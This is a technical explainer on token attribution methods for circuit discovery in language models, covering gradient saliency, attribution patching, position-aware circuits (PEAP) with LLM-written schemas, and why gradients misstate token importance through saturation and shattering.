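# Attributing Language Model Outputs to Input Tokens: Alternatives to Gradient Saliency for Circuit Discovery

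## Tokens, gradients and circuits

Token attribution scores each token in a prompt by how much it contributed to a language model's output. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers first used these scores to explain single predictions. They now also use them in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into understandable parts. There, the scores can help researchers decide which tokens to represent separately in a circuit, which is a small map of the parts of a model that carry out one task. Scores computed from a gradient take the least compute, but they can be misleading. Several alternatives take more compute, so researchers have to choose which score should determine the tokens a circuit is organised around.

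### One prompt through the model

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), became a standard test case after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, which makes it practical to analyze in detail.

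The prompt has fourteen tokens, counting the comma. For each one, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The model then carries one running vector per position through twelve layers. Interpretability researchers call these vectors the residual stream because every layer reads from them and adds its results back.

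Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (a small conventional neural network). Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads. At every position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mix of information from them. A head has no access to later positions, so nothing the model computes at the first "John" can depend on "John" appearing again. The MLP works on each position separately.

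After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, the one above "to", by an "unembedding" matrix. This produces one number, called a logit, for each of roughly 50,000 possible next tokens. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small roughly follows three steps: it finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Each step happens at a particular position, so an account of the mechanism that left out positions would omit much of the explanation. "Duplicate token heads" act at the second "John" and attend back to the first. "S-inhibition heads" act at the final "to", where they pick up the duplication signal and steer later heads away from "John". "Name mover heads", also at "to", then copy "Mary" into the output.

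### The number being explained

Attribution needs a single number to attribute, the target metric. For the running prompt it is

$$M(x) = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, with the correct name ahead 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is also the logarithm of a probability ratio, so 3.56 means that the model considers "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". (The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. The rest goes to every other token in the vocabulary.)

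Much of the model's computation determines that a name should come next, or that the text is English, and this raises the logits of both names by similar amounts. Subtracting the "John" logit cancels most of this effect, as Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*. It does not remove a fixed bias in GPT-2 small that favours "John", the more common word, by about one logit whatever the prompt.

A token's importance is always relative to a metric, so the choice of metric also changes which tokens score highly. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". If the metric is the output for "barking" alone, gradient scores are usually highest for the last word of the prompt, which mostly determines the grammatical form of the next word. If the metric is the output for "barking"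 minus the output for "crying", "dog" stands out, and if "walking" replaces "crying", "stop" stands out.

### Two gradient scores

Write $e_t$ for the embedding of the token at position $t$. The gradient

$$g_t = \nabla_{e_t} M(x)$$

is a vector of 768 slopes, each giving the rate at which $M$ changes when one number in the embedding moves slightly. A single backward pass through the network (the same procedure that computes gradients in training) yields $g_t$ for all fourteen tokens at once. That is why gradient scores are so cheap.

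There are two common ways to boil the 768 slopes down to one score. The gradient norm adds up their absolute values:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(t) = \lVert g_t \rVert_1$$

Input × gradient takes the dot product with the embedding itself:

$$S_{\text{input}\times\text{grad}}(t) = e_t \cdot g_t$$

Gradient norm and input × gradient can give very different scores. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and a token has embedding $e_t = (3, -1)$ and gradient $g_t = (0.2, 0.6)$. The L1 norm of its gradient is 0.8, but its input × gradient score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The metric is sensitive to changes in this token's embedding, but to a first approximation the token makes no net contribution to the metric.

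The norm is also never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that pushes the model towards "Mary" from one that pushes it towards "John". Yin and Neubig left it out of their user study partly for that reason. Input × gradient keeps the sign. If the gradient stayed constant while the embedding shrank to zero, the metric would fall by $e_t \cdot g_t$, so the score is a first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing the token's embedding.

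Input erasure scores a token $t$ by $M(x) - M(x_{\neg t})$, where $x_{\neg t}$ is the prompt with $t$ zeroed or removed. It requires one extra run of the model per token, which is negligible for a fourteen-token prompt but substantial for long documents.

These basic scores do not reliably agree. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-2 small must predict either "has" or "have". Gradient norm, input × gradient and erasure all failed to single out the noun that determines the verb form, and their results also differed from one another. This is only one sentence, but a researcher who chose a score for convenience would have reached a different explanation with each.

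### Circuits and patching

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. The nodes of the full graph are the model's attention heads and MLPs, plus the embeddings at one end and the logits at the other. An edge runs from one node to a later node that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

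Most automated methods ignore position, so an edge in the circuit is included at all fourteen positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) instead gives every node a separate copy at each position and adds edges between positions. For IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting graph averages about 593,000 edges.

Which of them matter? The standard causal test is patching, which also goes by "activation patching" and several other names. It needs a counterfactual prompt, one with the key information changed. Haklay and colleagues use "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", where no name repeats and neither "Mary" nor "John" appears. The experimenter runs the model on this prompt and stores its internal values, then runs the original prompt again with one value overwritten by its stored counterpart. Everything downstream recomputes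 as usual. If $a$ is the original value and $a + \delta$ the replacement, the effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Overwriting with zeros would be simpler, but later parts of the model may depend on a typical value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. Patching instead uses a value that the model produces on some prompt.

The measured effects depend heavily on the choice of counterfactual. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John", to a third name such as "Sally". The first nine tokens are then the same in both prompts, and because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so is every internal value at those nine positions. Patching any of these values has exactly zero effect, even for the embedding of "Mary", the word the model has to copy. The effect is zero because the experiment holds "Mary" fixed, so it isn't evidence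 that the word is unimportant. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) go as far as saying in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual largely defines the task.

Putting counterfactual values into the original run, as above, tests whether a part is necessary, while putting original values into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient. In Nanda's example, either of two heads could perform the task alone, so neither appears to matter in the first test but both do in the second.

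### Estimating a patch from its slope

Every patch costs a run of the model, and 593,000 runs per prompt is not a serious plan. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces each run with a multiplication:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta \cdot \nabla_a M$$

This product of the change in the activation and the gradient of the metric is a first-order estimate of $\Delta$. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every patch in the model. Nanda estimates that this takes about 30,000 times less compute than separately patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the same estimate to edges. The score for an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is the change in $u$'s output times the gradient at $v$'s input.

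Input × gradient multiplies a token's embedding $e_t$ by a gradient, and attribution patching multiplies a difference between two activations by a gradient. Subtracting a reference embedding from $e_t$ first makes the two formulas essentially identical, as Hanna and colleagues observe. These token and circuit scores therefore both assume that the slope at the original prompt holds all the way to the replacement.

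How good is the approximation? Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out what it omits:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The leading error therefore grows with the square of the swap's size. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, and measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects in each. The average error on those five ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, and was 18% for GPT-2 on IOI. Even with an 18% error, one attention head in layer 4 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, so a 20-head circuit chosen from the estimates would leave it out.

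On another task, completing the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and true edge effects (R² = 0.27). Their estimates still recovered known circuits better than a slower method built on real patching in two of three tasks. Apparently, inaccurate estimates can still give a useful ranking. It is unclear whether that ranking is accurate enough near the cut-off that decides which parts are in the circuit.

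The gradient estimate may be less accurate for tokens than for heads. Nanda found it decent for small activations, such as the output of a single head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. At the model's input, the embedding makes up nearly all of the residual stream. Nanda also suspects that embeddings suit linear approximation poorly, because only about 50,000 of them exist and the points between them don't correspond to any text. The gradient can also be close to zero at the prompt even though the token matters, a problem known as saturation.

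### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers use the word "faithful" for both circuits and attributions, and the tests behind it are different.

Circuit faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The experimenter patches every edge outside the circuit and measures what is left of the metric. Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

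where $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit $C$, for the full network $N$, and for the network with everything knocked out, $\varnothing$. If the full model scores 3.5, the knocked-out model 0 and the circuit 2.8, then $f$ is 0.8. The number is touchier than it looks: according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), small and reasonable-seeming changes in how one does the knocking out often shift the score significantly.

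Attribution faithfulness is how well token scores predict changes in the output when tokens are altered or removed. A typical test is deletion, which removes tokens in order of their scores and checks whether the output degrades accordingly. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes this test. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for treating this kind of faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible for any explanation to meet.

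A circuit can need a token's position even when the token itself is unimportant, as the final "to" in the running prompt shows. Both the original and the counterfactual prompt end in "to", so patching its embedding changes nothing, and a token score faithful to that swap should be zero. But the S-inhibition heads and the name movers operate at that position, and a circuit without it could not produce an answer.

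Haklay and colleagues use an input × gradient score to mark important tokens. A language model then uses the marks to divide prompts into spans, which serve as positions in the circuit. The choice of score should therefore be judged by how faithful the resulting circuit is. If another score predicts the effect of deleting tokens more accurately, that counts in its favour, but it still has to produce a more faithful circuit.

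## How a gradient score shapes a circuit

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), the circuit-finding method of Haklay and colleagues, uses gradients both to rank edges and to pick out the tokens that should get their own position in the circuit. The token scores affect edges only indirectly. PEAP applies a threshold to them, and a language model then uses the result to decide how to divide prompts into pieces. How much a better token score could improve the circuit depends on how much of the score's information remains after those two steps.

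### Why positions matter

Syed and colleagues designed edge attribution patching for circuits that ignore position, so each edge needs one score for the whole prompt. This score is usually the sum of the edge's scores at all positions, but summing can go wrong in two ways.

Suppose an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. Its total is 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3, even though its effects are far larger. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation. The other problem is overestimation. An edge that scores 1.5 and 1.5 has a higher total than one that scores 2 and 0, even though the second edge has the largest single effect. That ranking is defensible if a circuit has to include an edge at every position or none, but wasteful if it can include an edge at only the position where it matters.

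To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts in two ways. One ranking summed absolute scores over positions and prompts, so nothing could cancel. The other summed signed scores over positions within each prompt, then took absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. As a control, they used the same way of summing on three different subsets of the data, and the top 1% differed by 3.9%. For the top 10%, the difference was 12.1%, against 2.3% in the control. Overestimation is about as common. Ranking edges by their largest absolute score at any position, instead of by the sum, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, against 3.6% in the control.

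These figures show that the rankings disagree, which doesn't yet mean that ignoring position gives a worse circuit. For that, Haklay and colleagues turned to the Greater-Than task. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. The counterfactual prompt has 1701 as the starting year, and the metric is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. Position-aware circuits were about as faithful as position-free circuits with orders of magnitude more edges. (Some of that saving comes by construction, since a position-free circuit has to include each of its edges at every position.)

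Researchers still often leave positions out of their circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models to see whether the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words. They defined the circuits only by edges between components, so they could not test for differences at the level of positions.

### Scoring an edge between positions

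For an edge that stays at one position, PEAP uses the ordinary attribution patching estimate. Edges between positions run through attention and need their own formula. At position $t$, an attention head compares a query vector $q_t$ with the key vectors of positions 1 to $t$. The result determines how much of each position's value vector goes into the output:

$$z_t = W_O\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K_t^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_t$$

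$K_t$ and $V_t$ stack the keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $W_O$ writes the result back to the residual stream. Each pair of positions has three edges per head, one each for the query, the key and the value. Take the edge that carries the value vector from "Mary", at position 2, to the final "to", at position 14. PEAP swaps in the value vector from the counterfactual run, recomputes the head's output at position 14 to get $z_{14}^*$, and scores the edge as

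$$\hat{\Delta} = (z_{14}^* - z_{14})^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_{14}} M$$

PEAP computes the effect on the head's output exactly and assumes linearity only downstream of the head. This helps because a softmax's gradient can be close to zero. If a head already puts 99% of its attention on one token, nudging that token's key changes almost nothing, but replacing the key might shift the head's attention entirely to other tokens, which a pure gradient estimate would miss.

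Including positions makes the graph very large, with an average of 25.7 million edges for IOI prompts in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

### Prompts of different lengths

One prompt is not enough to identify a circuit, so PEAP averages each edge's score over many prompts. This is easy on Greater-Than, because every prompt has the same number of tokens and the token at a given position always plays the same role. Most datasets lack this alignment. If "the Black Plague" replaces "the war", every later token shifts position, and an edge between positions 8 and 12 connects different words, so averaging its scores across the prompts would be meaningless.

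Haklay and colleagues therefore average over roles. They divide every prompt in the dataset into the same ordered list of labelled spans, called a schema. Each span is a run of consecutive tokens that counts as one position in the circuit. Their hand-written schema for the IOI prompt about Mary and John has nine spans: "When", "Mary", "and", the first "John", "went", "to the store,", the second "John", "gave a drink" and the final "to". A span called "Subject" can hold either "War" or "Black Plague".

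The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, since attention runs only from later positions back to earlier ones. This is a restriction even on IOI, where half of the original prompts put the repeated name first ("When John and Mary..."). Haklay and colleagues wrote a second schema for those prompts and treated them as a separate dataset. A single schema could cover both types only by putting the first two names in one span, which would mix the signals of the name the model should output and the name it should avoid.

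Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, automated this step. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B didn't apply schemas reliably enough. Claude can divide a sentence by grammar and meaning, but it has no access to what GPT-2 small computes on that sentence, so a schema that makes sense to a reader may still group tokens that GPT-2 small handles separately. The gradient is meant to supply the missing information about GPT-2 small's computation.

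### From gradient to mask

The token score is the norm of input × gradient:

$$s(t) = \lVert e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} M(x) \rVert$$

A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and a token counts as important if its share is larger than an equal split would give it:

$$m(t) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{e^{s(t)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(i)}} > \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $n$ is the number of tokens. For the fourteen-token prompt about Mary and John, the cut-off is a share of about 7.1%. The resulting list of ones and zeros is the mask.

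The formula for $s(t)$ is ambiguous, though the score is non-negative on every reading. If the dot means a dot product, the result is a single number and $s(t)$ is its absolute value. If it means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, the result is another vector, and its norm could be the sum of the absolute entries (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). The earlier example token, with embedding (3, −1) and gradient (0.2, 0.6), scores 0 by dot product, 0.85 by L2 and 1.2 by L1. The published paper does not specify which to use, so anyone who wants to reproduce the masks would need to take the calculation from the released code.

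Haklay and colleagues then sample fifteen prompts in three groups of five, and Claude proposes a schema for each group from the tokens and their masks. Claude then sees all fifteen prompts and the three proposals, and merges the proposals into one schema. Haklay and colleagues instruct Claude to give a token with a 1 its own span, but only if that token or its role has a 1 in many of the prompts. They also require the last token to have its own span regardless of its mask value, so the final "to" gets one even when its score is low.

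In a printed example of this exchange, Claude follows the masks only loosely. The five prompts all begin "Then," and go on to name two people. The "and" between the names and the comma after "Then" each have a 1 in two of the five masks, but Claude gives the "and" its own span and the comma none. The punctuation mark in the middle of the prompt has a 0 in all five masks and still gets a span. Claude evidently uses both the masks and its own division of the sentence. A moderately wrong token score may therefore do no harm, as long as Claude would have separated the missed tokens anyway.

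### The mask depends on the units of the score

Softmax is an odd choice for a threshold because adding the same number to every score changes nothing, but multiplying every score by the same number can change the mask completely. Here are five tokens, for which the cut-off is 20%, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and then with those scores multiplied by 20.

| Token | Score | Share | Mask | Score × 20 | Share | Mask |
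|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 18.4% | 0 | 2 | 1.4% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20.3% | 1 | 4 | 10.4% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 18.4% | 0 | 2 | 1.4% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 22.5% | 1 | 6 | 76.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 20.3% | 1 | 4 | 10.4% | 0 |

The ranking is identical, and so are the ratios between the scores, but the mask goes from three tokens to one. Taking logarithms in the mask rule shows why. A token gets a 1 exactly when

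$$s(t) > \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(i)}\right)$$

When all the scores are small, the right-hand side is close to their average, so the rule gives a 1 to every token that scores above average. When the scores are large, the biggest one dominates the sum, and the right-hand side approaches that top score minus $\ln n$. It never falls below that value, so in a fourteen-token prompt, a token that scores more than 2.6 below the top token can't get a 1, however important it is compared with the rest.

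The 2.6 is in the units of the metric, because input × gradient has those units. On IOI the metric is a logit difference, so the rule compares tokens on a scale of a few logits. On Greater-Than it is a difference between probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the token scores are probably much smaller and the rule is closer to "above average". The same formula may therefore be strict on one task and lenient on another. Its strictness may even vary between prompts within a task, because the metric is steeper on some prompts than on others.

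The unspecified norm also matters here. GPT-2 small's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and the L1 norm of a vector that size can be up to about 28 times its L2 norm. That factor is larger than the 20 in the table, and most readers of the formula wouldn't notice the choice of norm behind it.

Swapping another attribution method into the pipeline and comparing the resulting circuits is therefore risky. Suppose the new method ranks tokens as the gradient does but produces scores twenty times larger. Its masks would be sparser, the schema might have fewer spans, and the circuit could come out worse. A researcher might then blame the attribution method when only the scale of the scores had changed. Rescaling each prompt's scores to sum to 1 before the softmax would avoid this problem. In the example, both columns of scores would then mark the same three tokens. Marking a fixed number of top-scoring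 tokens would also avoid the problem.

Negative scores cause a different problem. Several attribution methods give them to tokens that push the model away from the correct answer, and the exponential turns a large negative score into a tiny share. For example, with scores of 0.5, −2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the rule marks every token except the second, even though the second has the largest effect. With absolute values, it marks only the second. A circuit has to represent influences in both directions, so signed scores need to be converted to absolute values before they are used as a mask. Gradient scores do not need this step because they are norms, which are never negative.

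### From schema to circuit

Once the schema is fixed, Claude uses it to assign every token in the dataset to a span, one prompt at a time. It no longer has access to the masks. An automatic check rejects the result if a span is missing or out of order, or if any token is unassigned, and Claude gets up to three attempts. Haklay and colleagues count a run as successful if at least 90% of the prompts pass.

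PEAP computes edge scores on each prompt's own tokens, then adds them up within spans and averages over prompts. For an edge $e$ between two spans,

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $g_x(e')$ is the score of a token-level edge in prompt $x$, and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges that run between those two spans in that prompt.

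A greedy algorithm, adapted from one by Hanna and colleagues, builds the circuit backwards from the logits at the final position. At each step, it considers the edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with the node at its other end. The simpler method of taking the top-scoring edges overall might select edges that don't connect to each other. After a set number of steps, the algorithm deletes any node that no path links to an embedding. To test the circuit on a prompt, the experimenter translates each span-level edge back into all of its token-level edges and patches everything else.

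The formula for $g_S$ shows how a missed token affects the circuit. The inner sum is signed, so if an edge has a positive score at one token in a span and a negative score at another, the scores cancel, which is the problem PEAP was meant to solve. Long spans also make the circuit larger. "To the store," has four tokens and "gave a drink" has three, so including one value edge between those spans means including twelve token-level edges, even if only one of them has any effect.

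Splitting a span unnecessarily seems less harmful, because the scores stay separate and the greedy algorithm can leave out the useless part. The main drawback is that Claude has to find every span in every prompt, so more spans mean more chances to fail. If that is right, a token score that marks a few tokens too many is safer than one that misses a few, and the sparse masks that come from large scores are the greater risk.

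### What the mask adds

Haklay and colleagues tested the pipeline on three tasks, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. For IOI, they used GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B and kept only the prompts that the model answers correctly. They ran Greater-Than only on GPT-2 small, because Llama-3-8B splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token and fails the task entirely. They ran Winobias, which tests for gender bias, on Llama-3-8B. In one of its sentences, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the task is to identify whom "she" refers to. They kept the prompts where the model follows the stereotype and answers incorrectly.

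Their preferred measure is hard faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the same next token as the full model. They also report soft faithfulness, the circuit's metric divided by the full model's. They compared schemas written by people, by Claude alone, and by Claude with the masks. In the main results, circuits with any of these schemas reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-free circuits, and adding the masks brought a further improvement, which they call significant.

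Greater-Than shows most clearly how the masks can help. Without them, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span. With them, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema does. GPT-2 small splits "1741" into the tokens "17" and "41", and only "41" differs in the counterfactual prompt. Since "17" comes before the change, the edges that carry keys or values from it to later positions score exactly zero. Joining the two tokens in one span therefore adds edges to the circuit that contribute nothing. This probably explains why the circuits from the schema Claude made without masks were less faithful at small sizes, but it doesn't explain why they became more faithful than the others at large sizes.

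For each method, the main results come from whichever of three runs had the most valid prompts. This choice hides how much the runs vary, though it doesn't favour any particular faithfulness result. With masks, the share of valid IOI prompts for GPT-2 small was 88.5%, 98.7% and 65.2% across the three runs. The appendix reports faithfulness for all three, and the evidence for the mask looks weaker there.

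| Task and model | Main results | All three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Schema with masks about equal to the human one | Same pattern in every run |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Schema with masks close to the human one | Gap between schemas shrinks in several runs |
| IOI, Llama-3-8B | Automatic schemas slightly better than the human one | No significant difference between the three schemas |
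| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | Masks improve faithfulness to about the human level | Hard to name a best method; human schema best at matching the model's predictions |

Greater-Than is the most consistent result, but Haklay and colleagues call it a trivial case because every word could reasonably have its own span. Winobias is closer to realistic text, but its soft faithfulness falls before it rises as the circuit grows, which makes it difficult to rank the schemas by that measure. This happens because the researchers selected prompts that the full model gets wrong, and small circuits tend to answer them correctly. The biased answer becomes dominant only in larger circuits.

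On IOI with Llama-3-8B, a schema written with no information about the model's internals does as well as one written with masks, and both do as well as the human schema. Since removing the gradient makes no clear difference here, a better token score is unlikely to make one. A fair test of other attribution methods would need tasks where the mask changes the schema in a way that matters, as it does when it splits the year.

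It would also need to compare circuits by the computation they perform. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated runs of a discovery algorithm on the same kind of input return different sets of edges that perform the same computation. Two token scores that lead to different circuits may therefore be equally good. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn against a lenient test that keeps all the outgoing edges of every selected node, which inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in their experiments. PEAP's evaluation avoids this inflation by keeping only the selected edges.

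### Two other token scores

Haklay and colleagues tried two of the many other attribution methods they could have used. One patches the embedding of each token in turn and measures the change in the metric. The other estimates the effect of every node by attribution patching, then adds up the estimates at each position to score its importance. Both used averages from The Pile, a large collection of general text, as replacement values. The resulting schemas closely resembled the ones from input × gradient. The researchers kept input × gradient because the alternatives rely on a counterfactual dataset, which adds complexity.

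The resemblance is good but limited evidence for the gradient. Patching an embedding tests an actual change to the input and doesn't assume that the model responds linearly, so if it leads to nearly the same schema, the gradient's errors can't have mattered much on these prompts. But Haklay and colleagues don't quantify how close the schemas were or report the faithfulness of circuits built from the alternatives. The prompts are also short, and a reader could guess most of the important tokens. Claude is given the words as well as the masks, so quite different masks could lead it to the same schema.

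Their reason for keeping the gradient is less convincing. Edge scoring already needs replacement values, and its requirements are much stricter. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), a reliable edge ranking depends on a counterfactual prompt that differs from the original only in the feature under study, with the same form, length and tokenization. Preparing such prompts is harder than computing average embeddings from general text, which needs no matching. Some alternatives don't need any extra data. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and the reference can be zero.

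Saving computing time, the usual argument for the gradient, is also not a good reason to use it here, because Claude receives masks for only fifteen prompts. Patching every embedding in fifteen prompts of about fifteen tokens takes around 225 extra runs of the model, which is trivial compared with scoring millions of edges on 500 prompts. Even a method that needed a hundred runs per token would be practical on prompts this short.

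Replacing the gradient in the edge scores is a separate change, which researchers have now tried on larger models. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used PEAP to study how five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters grade text. They paired prompts of equal token length, and in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the grading signal. For two of the models, they repeated the search with LRPEAP, a variant that keeps the position-aware edges but replaces the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses special rules to pass importance scores backwards through the network. Both models showed the same core grading circuit in their middle and late layers, with an overlap far above chance.

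## Why the gradient at one point misstates a token's importance

Gradient saliency has three problems with different causes. Gradients can vary sharply between nearly identical inputs, which is the noise people often complain about, and averaging can help with that. Averaging does little when the gradient is close to zero because the model is already confident, and it can't recover a sign that the score has discarded. Anyone choosing a replacement for PEAP's token score needs to know which of these problems the replacement fixes.

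### Saturation

The standard example of saturation comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It is a network with one input and one neuron:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a function uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused that change. But the function is flat at 2, so both the gradient and input × gradient are 0 there. Integrated gradients would average the slope between 0 and 2 and give x the full credit of 1.

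Erasing x also gives the right answer here, because the output drops from 1 to 0. But erasing one token at a time fails when two tokens provide the same evidence. If the output is $f(x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and removing either input leaves the output at 1. We see that they matter only when we remove both, which drops the output to 0. Such redundancy is probably common in text.

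A softmax saturates more gradually. With two options whose scores differ by $z$, the first gets probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

Suppose one token accounts for the whole gap, so that removing it lowers $z$ to 0 and $p$ to 0.5. The gradient's estimate of the drop in $p$ is the slope times $z$.

| Gap z | Probability p | Slope p(1 − p) | Estimated drop | Actual drop |
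|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.453 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.006 | 0.499 |

The actual drop grows with the gap, while the estimate shrinks. At a gap of 7, the estimate is too small by a factor of almost 80. The gradient therefore assigns lower importance to tokens whose evidence is more decisive.

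Language models have a softmax at the output and another in every attention head. Some metrics avoid the output softmax, such as the logit difference used for IOI. The Greater-Than metric passes through it because it is a difference of probabilities. Taking the logarithm of a single probability isn't enough, because the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the token's logit is $1 - p$, which also vanishes as the model becomes confident in that token. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for steering language models away from false or toxic answers, cites saturation as one reason for using integrated gradients instead of plain ones.

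The softmaxes inside the attention heads remain whichever metric is used. According to *AtP* (2024), they cause plain attribution patching to badly underestimate the importance of many keys and queries.

### Gradients that jump around

Two papers from 2017 examined the opposite problem, where the gradient is large but changes abruptly from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues built toy networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU neurons per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise.

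They also proved that in a plain ReLU network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers up to the output. For 24 layers that is about 0.00000006. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$ when combined with batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer. For 24 layers that is about 0.2.

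This is weak evidence about language models because the proof covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. They also found that networks with skip connections are more resistant to shattering, and transformers use skip connections throughout.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked a trained image classifier's gradient for one pixel as they moved from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looks the same to a person. The gradient fluctuated sharply, although the classifier gave the correct label at every step. They suggested that the speckle in saliency maps comes from such meaningless local variation, but acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really be important to the network.

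If the gradient varies a lot near the prompt's embeddings, its value at the prompt is a poor guide to the effect of changing a whole word. This variation therefore matters for text, even though nobody makes imperceptible changes to a token's embedding in ordinary use.

### A tiny nudge and a new word

Even a smooth gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, while replacing or deleting a word is a large change. With the softmax, this mismatch can also exaggerate a token's effect. At $z = 0$ the slope is 0.25, so extrapolating from it predicts that lowering $z$ by 10 will reduce the probability by 2.5, but the probability starts at 0.5 and can't fall by more than that.

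A second mismatch would remain even if the model were exactly linear, because a token's estimated effect depends on what replaces it. The earlier token has embedding (3, −1) and gradient (0.2, 0.6). Setting the embedding to zero has an estimated effect of 0. Replacing it with a word at (1, 2) changes the embedding by (−2, 3), which should raise the metric by 1.4. Replacing it with a word at (4, −3) should lower the metric by 1.0. All three estimates use the same gradient and would be correct for a linear model, but input × gradient gives only the one for zero, which isn't the embedding of a word. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the reference point, here the replacement embedding, among the choices that a study should report alongside its scores.

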